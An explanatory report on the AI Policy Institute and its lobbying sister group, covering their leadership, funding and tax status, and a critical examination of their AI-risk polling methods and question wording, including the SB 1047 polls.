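# The AI Policy Institute: Daniel Colson's polling and lobbying on AI risk

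## Who runs the AI Policy Institute and who pays for it

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US nonprofit that commissions opinion polls about artificial intelligence and takes the results to politicians and journalists. Daniel Colson, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in 2023 and is its executive director. He also runs a sister organisation, the AI Policy Network (AIPN), which lobbies Congress. Both concentrate on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Their main concern is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down these systems. AIPI tells donors on Manifund, a fundraising website for charitable projects, that it differs from most other US AI policy groups in its focus on these risks rather than "current harms" and in its access to policymakers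 in both parties.

### Colson and the founding

AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 by publishing a poll. The press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, also serves as a founding statement. In it, AIPI argued that most people in the field were either academics or had a vested interest in advancing AI, and that no organisation existed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and also recommend legislation, a gap it intended to fill.

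AIPI reasoned that elected officials had an incentive to slow AI development because they answer to voters, and most voters in the poll wanted it slowed. It conceded that this incentive was weak for the time being, because AI had so far had only moderate effects on people's lives and ranked below other political issues. Frequent polls would keep politicians and the press informed about voters' views and give AIPI standing with lawmakers as an expert source on AI safety.

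Before AIPI, Colson co-founded Reserve, a fintech company offering financial services in countries with high inflation and little financial infrastructure, and CampusPA, a personal assistant company. Reserve's backers included Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, one of the companies whose work AIPI now wants the government to regulate. According to the launch release, Colson spent half of his career on research into sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk. He helped the writer Samo Burja with *Great Founder Theory*, a manuscript on sociology, and in 2023 he was preparing articles on Palantir's AI targeting and command software, which Ukraine was using in the war. None of his published biographies mentions earlier work in polling or government. The release calls him "co-founder" in one place and sole founder in another, and names no other founder. AIPI now calls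 him the founder.

### One leadership, two tax categories

AIPI describes itself as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office and may lobby only to a limited extent. Many charities choose a fixed scale for that limit, which lets them spend on lobbying a fifth of their first $500,000 of yearly spending and shrinking shares of the rest, up to a lobbying maximum of $1 million. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025, so its limit on that scale would be about $187,000.

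AIPN is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation. It can make lobbying its main work, without the limits that apply to 501(c)(3) charities, but its donors generally can't deduct their donations from their taxable income.

For tax purposes, lobbying mostly means urging a position on specific legislation. A briefing for a member of Congress on how people might lose control of an AI system counts as education if nobody asks for a vote on a bill. AIPI can therefore pay for a good deal of contact with Congress, and AIPN can take over when the conversation turns to legislation. Jeff Starr, who handles operations and fundraising for both organisations, described AIPN's work in a 2025 appeal to donors, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*. He wrote that over the previous year AIPN had held more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress, usually dinners,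 split about evenly between the parties. He also wrote that AIPI supports AIPN's efforts in addition to operating as a survey research firm. AIPI thus measures public opinion and also helps AIPN ask Congress to act on it, and Colson directs both organisations.

AIPN also hires outside lobbyists. Starr named the Vogel Group, which advises on strategy, arranges contacts in Congress and helps manage the lobbying. A registration with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists AIPN as a client of a second firm, Skyline Capitol.

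### The staff

The fullest public list of AIPI's staff is on Manifund and dates from mid-2026. The institute's own website names only Colson and lists no advisory board, so it would not show later departures or appointments.

Mark Beall, the president, leads strategy and external affairs and has the most government experience of the group. He was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and later ran cloud computing programmes for the defence industry at Amazon Web Services. He then co-founded and led Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that the State Department paid $250,000 for a report on the national security risks of advanced AI. When the report came out in 2024, VentureBeat reported that Beall had just left the firm to start Americans for AI Safety, which he called, to his knowledge, the first super PAC devoted to AI safety. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited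 sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) His co-founder was Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. The super PAC and the report appeared on the same day, but Gladstone said it had no part in the timing and Beall ran the committee independently. At AIPN, Beall's title is President of Government Affairs, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* profile describes the job as directing AIPN's dealings with Congress and the executive branch. He has also testified to Congress about superintelligence.

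Peter Wildeford, head of policy, oversees the policy research. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and was its chief strategy officer. He is also a competitive forecaster, with results in the top 1% on the prediction site Metaculus. Daniel Eth, director of strategy, is in charge of educational materials. He has a doctorate in materials science from UCLA and later did AI governance research at Oxford. He studies whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improvement is rapid and self-reinforcing.

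Starr is chief operating officer and director of development. He spent more than 20 years in business, including at McKinsey and the software company SAP, and founded and sold his own software company. Min Goodman-Cheng, director of communications, worked on Capitol Hill for five years, most recently as communications director of the Senate banking committee under its Democratic chairman, Sherrod Brown. An associate, Philip Wieczorek, does research and tracks legislation for the senior staff.

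Colson, Beall, Eth and Starr also appear on AIPN's 2025 staff list. That list also includes Thomas Larsen, who guided AIPN's policy and legislative strategy while working as a researcher at the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Larsen had earlier co-founded the Center for AI Policy, another Washington advocacy group, and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is not on AIPI's 2026 list, but that list covers only the charity, so he may still work for AIPN.

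### The money

The two organisations report their finances separately, in appeals to donors about a year apart.

| | AIPI (from its 2026 appeal) | AIPN (from its 2025 appeal) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.12M spent | $1.17M needed |
| Raised in the previous 12 months | about $2.3M | $629,000 received, $125,000 pledged |
| Position at the time | balance of about $1.8M | $412,000 still to find |
| 2026 base budget | $3.87M | |

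In 2025, then, the lobbying body planned to spend about as much as the charity did. All of AIPN's money up to that point had come from individuals. Its Starr appeal sought $100,000 through Manifund towards the remaining gap, and Jesse Richardson gave the full amount. About 65% of AIPN's funding was for core staff and about 20% for outside lobbying firms. Only a small part of its spending appears as lobbying in federal disclosures. *AI Policy Network Inc*, a third-party tally on congress.wiki, counts $130,000 across four filings. Disclosure law does not cover general education, so the smaller figure is not in itself a discrepancy.

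AIPI planned to expand much faster in 2026, with a budget almost three and a half times what it spent the year before. It had less than half of that money in hand. Roughly 55% of the budget is for staff, and about a quarter, or a little under $1 million, is for polling, research and events.

AIPI attributes its $2.3 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund "plus" individual donors, but the two grants it itemises, of $200,000 and $1.435 million, come to only $1.635 million. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also puts AIPI's total at exactly $1,635,000, including the $200,000, which was an advance. The remaining $665,000 or so presumably came from the individual donors, whom AIPI does not name. If so, the fund supplied about 70% of the charity's income over the year.

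That source is, in practice, Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and organises their evaluation, and wealthy donors then pay for the grants. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that traced back to Tallinn, and he is the listed source of every grant to AIPI. The fund's grant list records two from 2024, of $300,000 and $142,000, before the far larger one in 2025.

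Tallinn relies on evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, to help choose the recipients. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at every applicant, and revises those estimates after discussion. Tallinn specifies how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software turns the inputs into recommended sums. In 2025 he could make final adjustments. The system favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everybody mildly likes, so a large grant need not reflect a consensus. In 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the three evaluators on a "Freedom Track" recommended AIPI's entire $142,000, while the six on the main track recommended nothing. A year later the main track recommended $958,000 and the Freedom Track $584,000. The "Fairness Track" recommended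 nothing for AIPI in either year.

The fund's list shows no 2026 grant to AIPI, although that year's main round, at $63.64 million, was the largest of the three and brought in a second major donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The list does not show who applied, and the fund warns that recent recommendations may be missing. Still, AIPI took most of its income from this fund in one year and then more than tripled its budget, so it would have had to find a good deal of money elsewhere.

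Tax filings don't help much in checking any of this. The fund paid its grants for AIPI to The Hack Foundation, a charity that began as the legal entity for a network of high-school coding clubs. It is now the "fiscal sponsor" of hundreds of unrelated groups, which means it extends its charitable status to them and handles their administration. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *The Hack Foundation* entry lists a fee of 7% of donations, which would come to about $114,000 on the 2025 grant. It describes the arrangement as a "direct project" model, in which each project is legally part of the sponsor and the sponsor files one tax return for all of them. ProPublica's *Hack Foundation* page, which reproduces data from those returns, shows revenue of $11.4 million for the whole foundation in 2023 and no separate line for AIPI. AIPI may since have obtained its own charitable status, but no separate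 return has been found, and AIPI is the only source for its figures on spending and reserves.

### From pressing lawmakers to independent research

In 2023 AIPI was open about wanting to change policy. It described its mission as channelling how Americans feel about AI in order to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and promised to advocate guardrails on the development of superintelligence. Its launch release said its "core mission" was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". This matters particularly for a polling organisation, because AIPI had adopted that conclusion before running most of its polls.

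The AI Policy Institute's website now describes it as "an independent research organization" that advances public understanding of powerful AI systems and helps to ground decisions in the best available evidence. It says the institute uses polls to track how concerned the public is and how much it supports various proposals. The description no longer mentions putting pressure on lawmakers, and the site identifies AIPN as a separate advocacy and lobbying body.

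Part of this change probably came about because Colson now had a 501(c)(4) to do the lobbying, which gave the charity good legal reasons to describe itself as a research and education group. The staff list also shows more capacity for policy research than the 2023 release did. But AIPI describes itself to donors in terms much closer to the original ones. On Manifund in 2026, it gives its mission as "to channel public concern into effective governance", and says it helps to "align political incentives" by raising voters' awareness and showing elected officials what voters prefer. It tells donors that success would be a large increase in awareness of AGI and superintelligence in Congress and among the public.

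AIPI can fairly be called "independent" in the sense of being independent of the AI industry. It presents itself as a counterweight to industry-funded narratives, and the one institutional funder it names is not an AI company. But AIPI is not neutral about the answers to its polls. It has a position on AI risk, its principal funder supports work on the same risk, and its executive director runs a lobbying group that benefits when the polls show strong demand for regulation. Plenty of advocacy groups commission sound surveys, so these ties don't make a poll wrong, but they are a reason to look more closely at which questions AIPI asks and how it words them than readers might if they saw the polls only as "research".

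## How the polls are made and what they find

AIPI ran its most recent national survey on June 10 and 11, 2026. It wrote the questions itself, put them to 1,007 people it describes as likely voters, and reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It also published the toplines, which give the overall results and the wording of each question, and the crosstabs, which split the results by group.

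### From web panel to weighted sample

The respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members sign up to take online surveys, usually for a small reward. AIPI reached them through the Cint Exchange, an online marketplace for survey respondents. Because panel members volunteer, rather than being picked at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, the pollster has to correct for differences between the respondents and the population.

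AIPI does this by weighting, which counts each member of an underrepresented group as more than one person and each member of an overrepresented group as less than one. It weights by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age, and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that some of the corrections were large. Only 55 of the 1,007 respondents, about 5%, were Hispanic, and AIPI weighted them up to 11%, so each counted roughly double. About 82% said they had voted in 2024, and AIPI weighted them up to 95%, so each non-voter counted as little more than a quarter of a person.

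AIPI does not explain how it identified likely voters. None of the published questions is about plans to vote, although AIPI may have asked such a question before the survey began.

AIPI also included attention checks, which test whether people are reading the questions. It kept respondents who failed but gave their answers less weight. It does not say what the checks were, how many people failed them or how much it reduced their weight.

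Those details matter because careless and dishonest respondents are common in this market. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 adults from Lucid Marketplace in November 2024. Cint, the company that supplied AIPI's respondents, bought Lucid in 2021. Mercer asked four trap questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly "no", and 18% of respondents answered "yes" to at least one. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. He also varied the order of the answers to 13 questions. Putting an answer first raised its share by 7 points on average, and by 3 points after he removed everyone who had failed a trap question.

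An error of 7 points could not reverse a result such as 78% to 8%. Random answers also pull lopsided results towards an even split, so careless respondents may have made some of AIPI's largest majorities look smaller than they are. Comparisons between groups are less reliable. Mercer found that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. AIPI reports that age produced the widest demographic split in its survey, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Part of that gap could come from careless respondents who falsely said they were young.

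The crosstabs contain a hint of the same problem. Of the 823 respondents who said they had voted in 2024, 61 (about 7%) named a candidate other than Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. In the election, about 2% of voters did. Weighting by past vote corrected this group's share of the sample, but it could not identify careless respondents who had named Trump or Harris.

### What the margin of error leaves out

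For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) when the result is near 50%. With 1,007 people, this comes to 3.1 points. AIPI reports 4.2 points, the margin for a random sample of about 540.

Weighting probably accounts for the difference. When some respondents count double and others count for a quarter, the result depends more on fewer people, so chance affects it more. AIPI deserves some credit for reporting the larger figure. If weighting reduces precision by the same proportion in the subgroups, the margin of error is about 7 points for the 339 Republicans and about 18 for the 55 Hispanic respondents.

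Even the larger figure covers only the chance variation in drawing a random sample, and AIPI did not draw one. If people who join survey panels worry more about AI than other voters of the same age, sex, race, education and voting record, weighting would not correct the resulting bias, and a larger sample would not reduce it. The margin also leaves out the effects of careless answers and question wording.

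For this reason the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading" (quoted by the pollster Langer in *Opt-in Online Research*, 2026). AAPOR's disclosure rules do allow pollsters to give a measure of precision for such samples, provided they describe in detail the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. AIPI's report has no such description.

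AIPI's main evidence for the quality of its panels is a 2023 check in which it commissioned YouGov, an established polling firm, to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording and the same target population. AIPI says the results "tracked closely across items", but gives no figures or link, and the data do not appear to be public. Even if the results were close, both polls could share the same errors, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and any slant in the wording would affect both.

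Some of AIPI's other results allow a rough comparison between its own web panels and YouGov's respondents. In *AIPI Survey*, which used those panels on May 3 of an unstated year, 50% agreed and 33% disagreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". In July 2023, 62% of YouGov's respondents agreed with the same statement and 26% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of AI polls updated until 2024. The shares who felt afraid of AI were much closer, at 53% and 55%. Opinion may have differed between the two dates, but the 12-point gap in agreement is a good reason to want the figures from the 2023 check.

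### What voters chose in June 2026

At the centre of the June survey are three forced choices, where respondents pick one of two policies or answer "not sure". The *AI Toplines* (2026) define the policies as follows:

- **No regulation:** AI systems face no regulatory requirements. Users carry all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models face no additional rules.
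- **Regulatory guardrails:** Companies must implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. These include guardrails against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make bioweapons or AI evading human control.
- **Ban:** Building AI systems more powerful than today's is illegal for the time being. Companies may build them only after further research proves that they would be safe.

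Respondents chose guardrails, which AIPI also calls mandatory standards, over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over a ban by 66% to 21%. When guardrails were not an option, they chose a ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. AIPI interprets this last result more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban. The other two results support that reading, because only about a fifth of respondents wanted a ban when they could choose guardrails instead.

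AIPI also reports majority support for federal oversight in all eight versions of the question, from 59% for national security testing to 78% for guardrails over no regulation. It says it used "split-sample experiments" to compare wordings, which would mean that different random groups saw different versions. But the crosstabs list at least 1,006 respondents for six of the eight questions, so almost everyone answered all six, one after another. Someone who has just endorsed one kind of safety review is likely to endorse the next, so the eight results are weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be. AIPI's highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, comes from an agree-or-disagree question with no opposing argument.

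Party made little difference to the answers. Among Democrats, 82% preferred guardrails to no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans, and the widest partisan gap on any policy AIPI highlights was 11 points, over export controls. Race sometimes made a larger difference, which the report does not discuss. White respondents preferred government-led to company-led safety standards by 67% to 20%, while Black respondents were almost evenly split, at 41% to 40%. Only 185 respondents were Black, but the 26-point gap in support for government-led standards is too large to be explained by chance alone.

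On state AI laws, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 50% would allow state regulation until Congress passes federal legislation. AIPI adds the last two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. That fairly describes what people want while there is no federal law. It does not measure opposition to preemption, a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, because the 50% who would allow state regulation for now might accept preemption once Congress had set national standards.

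AIPI tested local data centres with a similar set of pairings:

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% for no new data centres | 22% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% to 6% for guardrails | 20% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or no new data centres | 47% to 38% for guardrails | 15% |

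Support for keeping data centres out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, although the ban was worded the same way both times. The drop was 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The order of the answers probably doesn't explain it. The published questionnaire lists the ban second in the pairing where it got 57% and first where it got 38%, so any advantage from being listed first would have made the drop look smaller. The safeguards ranged from safety requirements to retraining for workers, and the poll cannot separate their effects. The result shows that a headline such as "57% would ban local data centres" depends heavily on the alternative offered, and that more than a third of voters objected even with safeguards.

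### From slowing AI to mandatory standards

For the AI Policy Institute's first poll, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from July 18 to 21, 2023. The institute announced in August that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, but other accounts give 82% instead of 72%. The discrepancy dates from the week of the launch, when The Hill reported 72% in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* and the Washington Examiner reported 82% in *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*. TIME repeated the 82% figure in 2024.

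Both figures are real, but they come from different questions, whose wording AI Impacts lists. On one, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". On the other, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", while 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly. The right figure for slowing AI is therefore 72%, since a person could favour going "slowly and deliberately" and be content with the current pace. AIPI's release seems to have paired the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other. The opposing share is less certain, because *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives 72% to 8% for one version of the question and 72% to 15% for a more detailed one.

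The launch release also gives two figures for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in its introduction and 86% in its list of findings. The breakdown in AI Impacts' catalogue supports 86%: 28% thought this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. So only about half of the voters thought a catastrophe more than "somewhat" likely. Support was also lower for a concrete way of slowing AI, a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, with 49% in favour and 25% against.

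AIPI polled voters on mandatory standards from the start. In the same 2023 survey, voters agreed by 65% to 11% that companies should have to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them. The main change over the next three years was how prominently AIPI featured such proposals.

In June 2024, AIPI polled 1,040 people about competition with China. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. Half of voters wanted the US to use its lead to impose safety restrictions and testing requirements that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to race ahead for a decisive advantage. Colson told TIME that the public did not see stopping AI development as an option but thought it risky to give the industry free rein. He said people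 overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" of development with guardrails.

AIPI tested that idea directly in January 2025, in a poll of 1,228 people for the AI news site Transformer. The article, *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, led with a 73% to 7% majority for safety mandates over no regulation. AIPI used the same three pairings in June 2026, which makes it tempting to read the two polls as a trend:

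| Pairing | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 73% to 7% (20% not sure) | 78% to 8% (14% not sure) |
| Mandatory standards over a ban | 58% to 20% (22% not sure) | 66% to 21% (13% not sure) |
| A ban over no regulation | 48% to 18% (34% not sure) | 63% to 17% (19% not sure) |

The standards option changed between the two polls. In the 2025 version, set out in *AIPI Toplines*, companies could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks. The 2026 version has no such board, so respondents were judging a milder policy, and their higher support for it does not show that opinion changed.

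The question offering a choice between a ban and no regulation kept almost the same wording, and support for a ban rose 15 points. "Not sure" answers fell by the same amount, while support for no regulation barely changed. Some undecided people may have decided to support a ban. But AIPI had also switched from a general sample to likely voters, who probably hold firmer views, and had begun to give less weight to people who failed attention checks. Either change could have reduced the number of "not sure" answers.

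AIPI has used nearly the same question over time to ask whether people are more concerned or excited about AI. The share who were more concerned was 62% in July 2023, 50% in January 2025 and 56% in June 2026. The first figure comes from YouGov's panel and the other two from AIPI's own web panels, so the fall and partial recovery could reflect differences in who answered as much as changes in opinion.

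By early 2026 AIPI was also polling voters in closely contested congressional races. *New Polling* (2026) covered 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, who preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8%, and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races, who preferred them by 81% to 6%. The announcement gives no results for individual districts, which would have averaged only about 280 respondents each. It quotes Mark Beall, in his role at AIPN, saying that the findings are why "we need AI legislation now".

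AIPI does not appear to have published another national poll since June 2026. In mid-November its home page still led with the 2023 results, including the 83% who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and the 82% who favored "slowing down the development of AI".

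## Does the question wording produce the answers?

Two pollsters got opposite answers from Californians about the same AI bill, SB 1047, within nine days in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, and made developers who had not taken proper precautions liable if their model caused a catastrophe. AIPI found 65% in favour and 25% against. A firm working for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

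| Poll (2024) | In favour | Against | Neutral or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | 65% | 25% | about 10% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI, late August | 70% | | |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 62% | 25% | about 13% |

### Two descriptions of one bill

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the Chamber's results along with the full questions. Respondents read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". They then read that such rules could drive investment and jobs out of California. The question gave no reason to support the bill and did not use the word "safety". In the previous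 question, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

The part about startups was also misleading. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million to train a model, which was above the estimated cost of any known model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also says that opponents misrepresented which developers the bill covered. Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, told the Prospect that the question used language from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "manipulative push poll question", meaning one worded to move people toward a particular answer.

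In the July poll, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) gave respondents arguments from both sides. It said the bill would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm, then presented supporters' warnings about cyber attacks and biological weapons. Last came the opponents' argument that the bill would harm innovation, "needlessly create red tape", push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. This is most of the Chamber's case, and respondents were most likely to remember it because it came last. But AIPI also had the opponents call the bill's supporters "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable.

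A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill compared the two questions for The American Prospect. The strategist called the Chamber's "really badly biased" and AIPI's "much fairer", but said people could argue about which points AIPI should have included. The magazine did not name the strategist, and its article was sympathetic to the bill, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence in favor of AIPI's wording.

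AIPI's July results also show how much wording could matter within a single survey. When AIPI asked about safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", without an opposing argument, 74% were in favour and 5% against. For a new state office to oversee compliance, 53% were in favour and 13% against. Republicans supported the safety measures by 66% to 9%, but the bill as a whole by only 44% to 33%. AIPI's press release for the poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, left out the 44% figure for Republicans. It also said support was "even higher" among independents, at 51%, although overall support was 59%. Colson called the results a "decisive public mandate".

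The rise to 65% in early August is small enough to be chance, and opposition rose by almost as much. In that survey AIPI also asked about changes proposed by the AI company Anthropic, including one that would let developers redact parts of their published safety protocols. Voters opposed such redactions by 51% to 25%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*. Few of them can have had a view on this beforehand, so their answers must have depended a good deal on how AIPI explained the issue. Colson nevertheless said the survey showed an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the companies' changes.

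The highest figure came from a poll commissioned in May by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill. *California Likely Voter Survey*, a memo on the results, reports 77% support, with 55% strongly in favour. Across the polls, support ranged from 28% in an opponent's poll to 77% in this one.

### The poll with an opponent of the bill

AIPI's best answer to the charge of slanted wording was a poll that Colson wrote with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI and opposed SB 1047. Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI put their questions to 1,018 likely California voters. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* says the collaboration followed "criticism of past public opinion research" on the bill, but does not identify the critics.

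The first question described the bill in more detail than AIPI's July version and mentioned more provisions an opponent might dislike: audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Opponents, whose argument came first, now warned that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, including research into making AI safer. They no longer accused anyone of fear mongering. Supporters again mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. The result was 62% to 25%, about the same as AIPI had found on its own.

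Two later questions gave respondents more to consider, and the bill's lead shrank:

| What respondents considered | With supporters | With opponents | Democrats with supporters | Republicans with supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill and brief arguments | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |
| Fuller arguments | 54% | 28% | 61% | 46% |
| Arguments with named backers and critics | 48% | 33% | 50% | 47% |

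The last drop came mainly from Democrats. The share of them siding with the supporters fell 11 points, while Republicans barely moved. The named critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, and the named backers included Elon Musk. Many Democrats were probably responding to the names. Voters hear such endorsements in a real campaign, so the 15-point lead may be a better guide to how the bill would have fared in one than the 37-point lead in AIPI's headline.

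The joint poll makes it hard to argue that AIPI had created a majority for SB 1047 by choosing weak opposing arguments. It also suggests that the Chamber's result came from its wording. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post supporting the bill on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the joint poll an "adversarial collaboration", which is a fair description of how the questions came about.

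But AIPI still ran the survey on web panels, so the collaboration could not correct any bias in who answered. Ball was also only one opponent, with his own concerns. The Chamber would presumably have mentioned jobs and companies leaving the state in the first question. And a poll that describes a bill fairly still measures how people react to the description rather than an opinion they already held.

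AIPI's release does not quote Ball on the results. He helped write the questions but did not come to support the bill. After the veto, he called it "a sweeping bill … biting off more than it could chew" in a newsletter quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute. He did like parts of it, and said on a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry".

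Carnegie California (2025), an organisation outside the dispute, surveyed 1,601 Californians through YouGov the summer after the veto and found support for similar requirements. Respondents thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and give a detailed plan for preventing harm, although they also wanted industry to help set the guidelines.

### The June 2026 questions

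In its June 2026 report, the AI Policy Institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", that it paired options in its forced choices with their "strongest objection", and that it used balanced framing with "no advocacy-push items". The published questionnaire supports these claims for some questions and contradicts them for others.

In the three central questions, respondents choose among no regulation, mandatory guardrails and a ban. They read about the extreme risks that guardrails would address, but they read no argument against guardrails, such as that they might slow innovation, cost companies money or help China. AIPI could reply that the alternative policy is itself the counterargument, but in the best-known result, 78% to 8%, the alternative is no regulation at all, and the question gives no reason to choose it.

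AIPI asked a better version of this question earlier in the survey, one that offered a milder alternative and a reason to choose it. Respondents first read that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, and that advanced models might need a review like the one for new drugs. They then chose between a formal safety review and "light-touch oversight", in which the government relies mostly on companies to test their own models. They preferred the safety review by 68% to 20%.

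The loss-of-control question has a different problem, because it asked respondents to agree or disagree with two statements at once, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who considers the risk remote but wants Congress to look into it could not answer accurately. Most such people would probably agree, and AIPI would count them among the 84% who endorsed both statements. Acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, would also raise the share who agreed.

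In another question, respondents chose which of two goals mattered more in AI policy. Keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage got 71%, while giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public got 17%. The framing seems unbalanced because the first option combines two popular aims and mentions enemies.

The order of the questions may have affected the answers too. If respondents saw them in the published order, they answered 13 questions about AI policy before AIPI asked whether they were more excited or concerned about AI. Two of the 13 mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and another included a warning about losing control of AI systems. The share who said they were more concerned, 56%, might have been smaller if AIPI had asked that question first.

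But AIPI's questionnaire also has eleven questions that give respondents a case for each side. Eight ask about a single proposal and include at least a sentence each from supporters and critics. The other three make respondents choose between approaches, with a short argument for each. A majority of respondents chose the safety measure on all eleven.

| Kind of question | In favour | Against, or for the alternative |
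|---|---|---|
| Three agree-or-disagree statements, no opposing case | 82–86% | 6–8% |
| Guardrails over no regulation, no opposing case | 78% | 8% |
| Eleven questions with a case for each side | 55–71% | 13–26% |

The policies differ, so the gaps between the rows only roughly measure the effect of wording. Still, they suggest that one-sided questions added perhaps 10 to 20 points to AIPI's most prominent figures, and that a majority would have supported the policies without the one-sided wording. Support was lowest for shared international safety standards, at 55% to 26%, and highest for mandatory safety tests before release, at 71% to 13%.

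One of the report's chart headings is simply wrong. It says that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The chart shows eight items, one of which is the question about America's enemies, a goal rather than an oversight measure. It leaves out five that did worse:

- a formal safety review instead of light-touch oversight (64%)
- required instead of voluntary review (62%)
- a focus on safety review instead of AI opportunity (62%)
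- government-led instead of company-led standards (61%)
- shared international standards (49%)

Two of these figures, 61% and 49%, appear in another chart on the previous page of the report. Four of the five are still clear majorities, so AIPI could have made nearly the same point accurately.

### What other pollsters find

Pollsters with no stake in the laws also find that most Americans are worried about AI and want more rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It described no threats or bill, and used a probability-based panel, which recruits members at random instead of accepting volunteers. In February and March, 65% said "too little" and 8% "too much". In June and July, starting a few days after AIPI's survey, the figures were 68% and 8%.

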